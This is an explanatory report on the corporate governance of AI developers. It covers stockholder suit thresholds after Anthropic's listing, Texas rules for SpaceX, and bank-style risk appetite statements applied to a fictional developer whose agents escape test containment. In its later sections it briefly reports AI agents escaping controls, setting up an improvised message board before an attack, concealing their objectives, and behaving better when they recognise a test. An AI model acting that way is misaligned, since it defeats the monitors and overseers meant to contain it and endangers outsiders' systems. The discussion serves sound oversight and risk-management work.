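At a valuation of $965 billion, 2% of Fir is worth $19.3 billion, if all its shares have the same value. The engineer could join with colleagues, but it would take 3,860 of them with $5 million of stock each. If Fir listed its shares at the same valuation, she would need only $2 million of stock.

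Even a founder of a private company might own too little stock to meet the ownership threshold alone. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those figures imply that a co-founder with 240 million shares owned about 1.4%, though the percentage could be higher if only outstanding shares are counted. Amazon and Google were probably the outside holders best able to meet the threshold alone, but they are unlikely to push for a slower release schedule.

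Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the balance between profit and the public interest, but the Trust owns only a single share, which has no claim on profits and no market. If section 367 means what it appears to mean, the Trust can't sue to enforce that balance without help from other stockholders, before or after a listing. It would have to rely on its power to replace directors.

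Since the listing, Anthropic's valuation no longer matters for the threshold, because $2 million is less than two percent of the company on either of two differing press figures. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 trillion at the offering price, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at a higher price of $97. The two reports probably counted different sets of shares. Two percent would be $30 billion on the first figure and $26 billion on the second. At $83 a share, a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares to reach $2 million, and quite a few employees may own that many.

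The section 367 threshold applies only to the balancing duty. The engineer's oversight claim requires only one share, whether the company is private or listed. An OpenAI stockholder might also avoid the threshold by suing over the charter clause that bars directors from considering profit on safety questions, since that claim would rest on the charter rather than the balancing duty. No court is known to have considered this argument.

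OpenAI was not known to have listed its shares by early December 2026, so the 2% rule still applies to it. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is well above 2%, but the Foundation has more direct ways to control the directors.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in an offering that closed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic sold another 313 million non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for about $26 billion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

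| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
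| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Zuckerberg's plan was meant to let him keep control while giving away his stock, and the Class F share does this for the founders. Lichtenberg reports that they can keep control even if they give away 98% of their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

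Outside investors have lost some formal power. Before the offering, holders of voting preferred stock elected their own director, according to loops. The general vote now decides all three seats that the Trust does not fill, and the founders hold a majority of that vote, so outside investors who dislike a change to the safety framework can't vote out the directors who approved it.

Stockholders can still sue, and a public listing makes that easier for reasons unrelated to voting. A waiver like the one in Grove's agreement ends when the company goes public. Pension funds with experienced lawyers can buy shares. The company must publish regular reports, which plaintiffs can compare with its conduct, and a fall in the stock price after an accident gives investors a measurable loss.

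SB 21, by contrast, favors directors. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, the law presumes that the director has no interest in a deal to which he or she is not a party, and only specific and substantial facts can rebut this. Directors will surely cite the presumption in disputes over demand futility, but a plaintiff would argue that it doesn't govern them because it appears in the part of the statute on dealings with insiders.

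A Delaware company's charter or bylaws may require stockholders to bring internal disputes only in Delaware's courts, which can make suing less convenient. Neither document may bar stockholders from those courts or make a stockholder who loses such a case pay the company's legal costs. Those limits would apply to any such clause at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### SpaceX and the Texas rule

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. It raised $75 billion in an offering in June 2026, CBS News reports. A Texas law of May 2025, Senate Bill 29, lets a listed corporation require stockholders to own a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of its shares, before they bring any derivative suit. Tesla, the electric car maker that Elon Musk leads along with SpaceX, adopted the full 3% within days.

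Delaware's 2% rule covers only the balancing duty, and the stake it requires becomes very small once a company lists. The Texas rule can cover every derivative claim, and listing makes a company eligible to use it. If a Texas developer worth $1 trillion used the rule in full, stockholders would need 3% of its stock, or $30 billion, to sue its directors for ignoring a warning about an AI agent. An engineer with one share, or with $2 million of stock, could not sue. In practice, only a few very large funds, business partners and founders could.

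A 2025 Texas law also restricts inspection by excluding emails and text messages from the records a stockholder can demand, unless the message itself carried out a corporate action.

Other developers could also leave Delaware, as SpaceX did. To move, Anthropic would generally need approval from its board and then its stockholders, as it would to drop its PBC status. In a 2025 case about the travel company TripAdvisor, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protects a decision to leave the state when nobody has sued or is about to. A developer that wanted to avoid stockholder suits would therefore be safer moving before an accident gave stockholders a reason to sue.

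### Would stockholders protect the public if they could?

There is a good argument that stockholders would not enforce these duties, because they invest to make money and receive the profits of a risky release while strangers bear much of the danger. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike the public benefit form because it gives the board more power than it gives them. If stockholders had stronger rights, those who want faster growth might use them to challenge a delayed release.

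Investors also seem willing to accept little voting power. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. An investor who has done well without much voting power may see no reason to spend money on a lawsuit.

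The best reply is that investors who own a little of everything can lose from a release that benefits the developer. Suppose a release would add $50 billion to the developer's value but carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs listed companies $10 trillion, for an expected cost of $100 billion. A founder whose wealth is all in the developer gains from the release. A fund that owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every listed company expects to gain $2.5 billion on the developer and lose $5 billion on the rest, so it should want the developer to wait.

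This gives large funds an interest in preventing catastrophes, but it is a poor basis for a lawsuit. Under the Meta ruling, the developer's directors owe a fund no duty to protect its other holdings, and a derivative suit would not recover its losses on them. Index funds also compete on low fees, and if one paid for a campaign, every rival would share the benefit. They own shares in chipmakers and cloud companies, which profit when AI developers hurry. Deaths that cost listed companies nothing don't affect the funds' returns.

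Relying on people other than investors to enforce these duties has also had problems. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed spectacularly, OpenAI nearly collapsed in 2023, and the third is Anthropic.

Public pension funds are the most likely plaintiffs, since they own shares across the market, have ongoing relationships with lawyers and have already sued Boeing's directors. They usually sue after the company has lost money. Before an accident, a fund worried about a weakened safety framework could write to the board, demand the minutes or sell its shares. At Anthropic it could also vote against a director, but the founders could outvote it.

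## Would bank-style risk appetite statements work for AI developers?

Stockholders usually sue after a loss, while bank supervisors try to prevent one by having the board decide in advance how much risk the bank will accept. The board records its decision in a risk appetite statement, with limits that require a response when the bank crosses them. AI developers could adopt most of this procedure now. Numerical limits are harder to set, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a bank calculates its likely losses on mortgages. Bank examiners also review a bank's limits, but no public agency yet does this for AI developers.

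### How a bank sets and enforces its limits

The main international text on risk appetite statements is the 2013 *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies. The *Principles* define a risk appetite statement as a written account of the types and total amount of risk an institution will accept, or avoid, to achieve its business objectives. In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted a more detailed version that lawyers call the heightened standards (12 CFR part 30, Appendix D).

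Together the two texts describe a yearly cycle:

1. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the statement, and the board approves it. It combines aims in words with limits in numbers.
2. Executives divide the overall limits among the bank's businesses.
3. A risk team independent of those businesses compares the bank's actual risks with the limits and reports to the board or its risk committee at least every quarter.
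4. Staff who find a breach report it under a protocol that ranks breaches by severity and specifies when to tell the board and the OCC. Someone must explain in writing how the bank will fix the breach, and those responsible face consequences.
5. Internal auditors or outsiders assess the arrangements at least once a year. The board or its risk committee also reviews and approves the statement at least once a year.
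6. Supervisors examine the result.

A bank might decide, for example, that a sudden rise of two percentage points in interest rates must never cut the value of its equity by more than 15%, and that its risk officer must warn the board if the loss would reach 12%.

The OCC's standards are most detailed on the risk team's independence. A chief risk executive ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the directors. The board or its risk committee approves this person's appointment, removal and pay. The risk team should tell directors when it disagrees significantly with the chief executive over risk, and when the chief executive departs significantly from the framework.

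The Financial Stability Board also considered whether directors should approve the statement or just receive it, which is the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their frameworks. It observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand their institution's risk appetite better than boards that only "note" it. It gave no figures, and directors who already take an interest in risk may be more likely to insist on a vote. It advised supervisors to read board minutes, where appropriate, to check that directors had not approved management's proposal without scrutiny.

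American regulators are retreating from parts of this model. The heightened standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and the OCC can extend them to smaller banks that are highly complex or unusually risky. In December 2025 the agency proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC criticized the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own standards in its Federal Register notice (2025), citing as one example the requirement that boards or their committees approve the risk appetite statement. The $50 billion threshold still applied in late August 2026, and no final rule raising it is known as of early December.

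A rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalized in August 2026 also narrows the grounds on which examiners can formally criticize a bank. They may issue a formal criticism, called a matter requiring attention, only if the bank has violated a banking law or if an imprudent practice has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. They can raise lesser weaknesses as informal observations, which the bank need not show its board.

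The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. A board that approved its risk appetite statement without reading it might now escape formal criticism until the neglect threatened the bank's finances.

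### Two banks that exceeded their own limits

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its board had set risk limits. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 on deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-dated securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

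In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, found that the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach by changing its model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. The longer a bank assumes depositors will keep their money there, the less exposed to rising rates it generally appears. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

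Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

Neither the directors nor the supervisors enforced the limits. Management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the cash problem until November 2022, and executives' pay did not depend on any measure of risk. An internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 noted that the bank was over its limit, yet examiners kept rating its handling of interest rate risk as satisfactory. The bank failed before they could complete a planned downgrade. The Federal Reserve (2023) cautions that its reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and finished in under seven weeks.

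Credit Suisse staff measured the danger in the bank's business with Archegos and let it continue. Archegos, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, had borrowed from several banks to build huge stock positions. It defaulted in March 2021 when prices fell, and Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. In August 2020, the bank had put its potential exposure to Archegos at $530 million, against a limit of $20 million, according to Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021). On another measure, which estimated exposure under a market scenario, Archegos passed 240% of its limit in July 2020 and stayed over the limit virtually every week until it defaulted, according to *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*.

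Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses* reports that the firm found no fraud and did not blame a lack of risk controls. Warnings did not get high enough in the company. The business that dealt with Archegos had its own risk team, which was part of what bankers call the first line, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice from PRA to Credit Suisse*. Hetzner's (2021) *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* reports that senior managers did not know about the exposure until the collapse. The bank then removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

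A rule that only the board could raise a limit probably wouldn't have saved either bank, because Silicon Valley Bank changed how it measured the risk and Credit Suisse kept operating above its limits.

Two failures reveal little about the average bank, since a limit that works rarely makes the news. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) scored large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 on the strength and independence of their risk management. A company scored higher if, for instance, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, or its board's risk committee met often. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their stock's worst days.

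The finding supports giving a risk officer real power. It is weaker evidence for risk appetite statements, which the score did not measure. Banks also chose their own arrangements, so cautious directors may have both hired strong risk officers and avoided bad loans. The study measured harm to banks and their investors, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

### A sample statement for one AI risk

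Ginkgo, a fictional AI developer, wants a risk appetite statement for the danger that its agents will escape their test environments and break into other people's computers. Its board might adopt the following text. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Aim | Ginkgo will not accept unauthorized access to anyone else's systems as the price of faster research or an earlier release. |
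| Limit | No more than 10 escapes in the standard containment test of 10,000 trials, and no confirmed entry into an outsider's system. |
| Early warning | Five escapes in the same test, or any unauthorized channel through which agents can reach each other or the internet. |
| Owner | The head of agent research must keep the company within the limit. The chief risk officer's staff, who do not report to the head of agent research, run the test and count the escapes. |
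| Escalation | The chief risk officer tells the board's safety committee about an early warning within five days and a breach within 24 hours. After a breach, the agents involved stop running until the committee approves a written repair plan. |
| Changes | Only the full board may raise the limit, weaken a trigger, or change the test or the definition of an escape. Executives may tighten the limit at any time. |
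| New tests | The chief risk officer may add a better test at any time, but must report the old test's results alongside it until the board retires the old one. |
| Review | The committee receives results every quarter, and the board votes on the whole statement every year. |

The "Changes" and "New tests" rows address the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, and the separate risk staff and 24-hour deadline address those at Credit Suisse. Anthropic says it no longer specifies its tests in advance because the best ones change too often for a board to approve. The rule on new tests also addresses this concern, since Ginkgo could adopt a better test immediately, but its executives could not use the switch to hide a bad result.

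The limit should specify the number of trials because a short test is easy to pass by luck. Suppose Ginkgo's agents escape in 3 of every 1,000 trials on average, three times the permitted rate. If each trial is independent, they would still pass a test of 1,000 trials, with one escape or none, about 20% of the time. Executives who ran the test five times and reported only the best result would have about a 67% chance of passing. A single test of 10,000 trials would reduce the chance of passing to less than 1 in 10,000.

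Under the early-warning rule, a board committee would have heard within five days about the improvised message board that an OpenAI team noticed before the attack on Hugging Face. But it is easy to write a trigger for a warning sign that has already appeared, so Ginkgo's staff would also need permission to escalate anything alarming that the list doesn't cover.

Current frameworks contain parts of a risk appetite statement. Anthropic's thresholds cannot change without a board vote, but they describe abilities in words rather than numbers, which leaves more room to argue over whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic also promises to tell the board promptly about serious breaches, but sets no specific deadline.

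OpenAI is further from the banking model. Its chief executive can change the framework, and its Safety Advisory Group would not meet the OCC's test for an independent risk team because executives appoint the members. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers, but those figures determine which dangers the framework covers. A bank-style limit would also state how likely such harm may become before the company must act.

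### Proposals from AI governance researchers

Ginkgo's board would still have to explain why it chose 10 escapes rather than 2 or 50, especially since stockholders could cite the number in a lawsuit. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a way to do this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish a risk threshold, which sets how much risk is too much, from the capability thresholds that current frameworks use. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

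Ginkgo could derive its limit on escapes in a similar way. Suppose the board will tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that an agent seriously damages an outsider's systems, and the agents carry out 1 million tasks a year. If they escape in ordinary work as often as the limit allows in testing, once per 1,000 tasks, there will be 1,000 escapes a year. If 1 escape in 100,000 causes serious damage, the annual chance of such damage is about 1%, so the limit fits the board's tolerance.

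If customers give the agents 10 million tasks a year, the chance of serious damage rises to almost 10% even though the company stays within its limit, so the board would have to tighten the limit as the business grew. Nobody has good evidence for the figure of 1 in 100,000, either. If it were really 1 in 1,000, the annual chance of serious damage at the original volume would be about 63%.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer set a risk tolerance and translate it into paired indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level. Ginkgo's statement lacks this pairing but could add it by requiring stronger isolation for agents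 that score higher on hacking tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) similarly uses "yellow lines" as early warnings before a model reaches a "red line" that it must not cross.

Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should also copy banks' internal auditors, who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors more accurate information about risks, and take whistleblowers' complaints. At Ginkgo, they could check whether the risk officer's staff had counted every escape. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures does part of this job, but it will miss things that a permanent team would see. Auditors also can't compensate for poor tests. They can confirm that staff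 ran the containment test properly, but not that an agent that passes it is safe.

Specialists seem to broadly support these structures. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) surveyed experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 practices, including a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal audit. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every practice, which gives a company little help in deciding which to pay for first. Anthropic and OpenAI already have board-level safety committees, so the more pressing need may be for independent staff who can tell those committees things that executives would prefer to leave out.

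### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks can estimate future losses from their records of many past loan defaults, but no AI developer has a comparable record of catastrophes. Even banks' models can be badly wrong about rare events, and an estimate for something that has never happened rests mostly on judgment.

Supporters usually argue that a developer can set limits on things it can count, such as test results and incidents. Banking offers some support for this, since the Financial Stability Board expects statements to cover risks that are hard to quantify, including reputational damage and unethical practices, and accepts qualitative assessments of risks that can't be quantified. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and if that is true, developers also have incidents to count.

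A proxy measure can mislead, however. Supervisors of mid-sized banks commonly used the share of "core deposits" to judge whether a bank's funding was stable. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank looked comparatively safe on that measure, although its deposits were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts that proved very volatile. A low number of escapes could similarly mislead Ginkgo's directors if the company's monitors missed most escapes, or if agents behaved better when they recognized a test. Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Ginkgo could plant known escapes in its logs and see how many its monitors found, which would at least show directors how far to trust the count.

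Stand-in measures are therefore more useful for deciding when to stop work than for showing that it is safe. Eleven escapes are a good reason to halt the agents and investigate, whatever the true chance of catastrophe, but a count of nine would not show that the chance is acceptable.

Banks also differ from AI developers because regulators require shareholders' capital to absorb a bank's losses first. The Financial Stability Board asks each institution to keep its appetite within its risk capacity, the most risk it can take with its present resources before it breaches its capital requirements or obligations to depositors and others. An AI developer could calculate how large a legal settlement it could survive, but directors could not use that figure to decide how many strangers' lives they may put at risk. A bank can also offset losses in one part of its business by taking less risk elsewhere,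 but a developer cannot make up for helping someone build a biological weapon by having fewer break-ins. Ginkgo would need a separate limit for each danger and could not exceed one by staying further below another.

Banking rules and AI frameworks also treat competitors differently. The Financial Stability Board advises institutions not to base their limits strictly on what their peers do, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both let rivals' behavior affect the safeguards they require of themselves in some circumstances. Before 2008, a bank could have defended reckless lending by saying that everyone else was doing it, and each bank that did so would have made the argument easier for the next. But AI developers also fear ceding the lead to a less careful rival, a concern that individual lenders rarely had to weigh. A statement modeled on the banks' could accommodate this concern by letting the board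 approve an exception with an expiry date, without changing the limit itself.

Outside supervision would be the hardest part to reproduce. By 2021, the Federal Reserve had expanded its team for Silicon Valley Bank to 20 people, who could examine confidential records while the bank was still operating. Their failure to act in time weakens the case for supervision, but it doesn't show that the bank would have done better without them. AI developers would have no such supervisors reading their risk appetite statements unless the law provided them. The twice-yearly outside verification proposed in Congress would come closest to this kind of supervision.

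Supervisors matter because the people who set a limit may not bear the harm it allows. The Federal Reserve says banks need outside oversight because the aims of directors and managers do not perfectly match the public's. Koessler and her colleagues similarly think regulators, rather than AI companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Until regulators do so, Ginkgo's directors could raise the limit from 10 escapes to 100 by majority vote and still comply with every other line of their statement.
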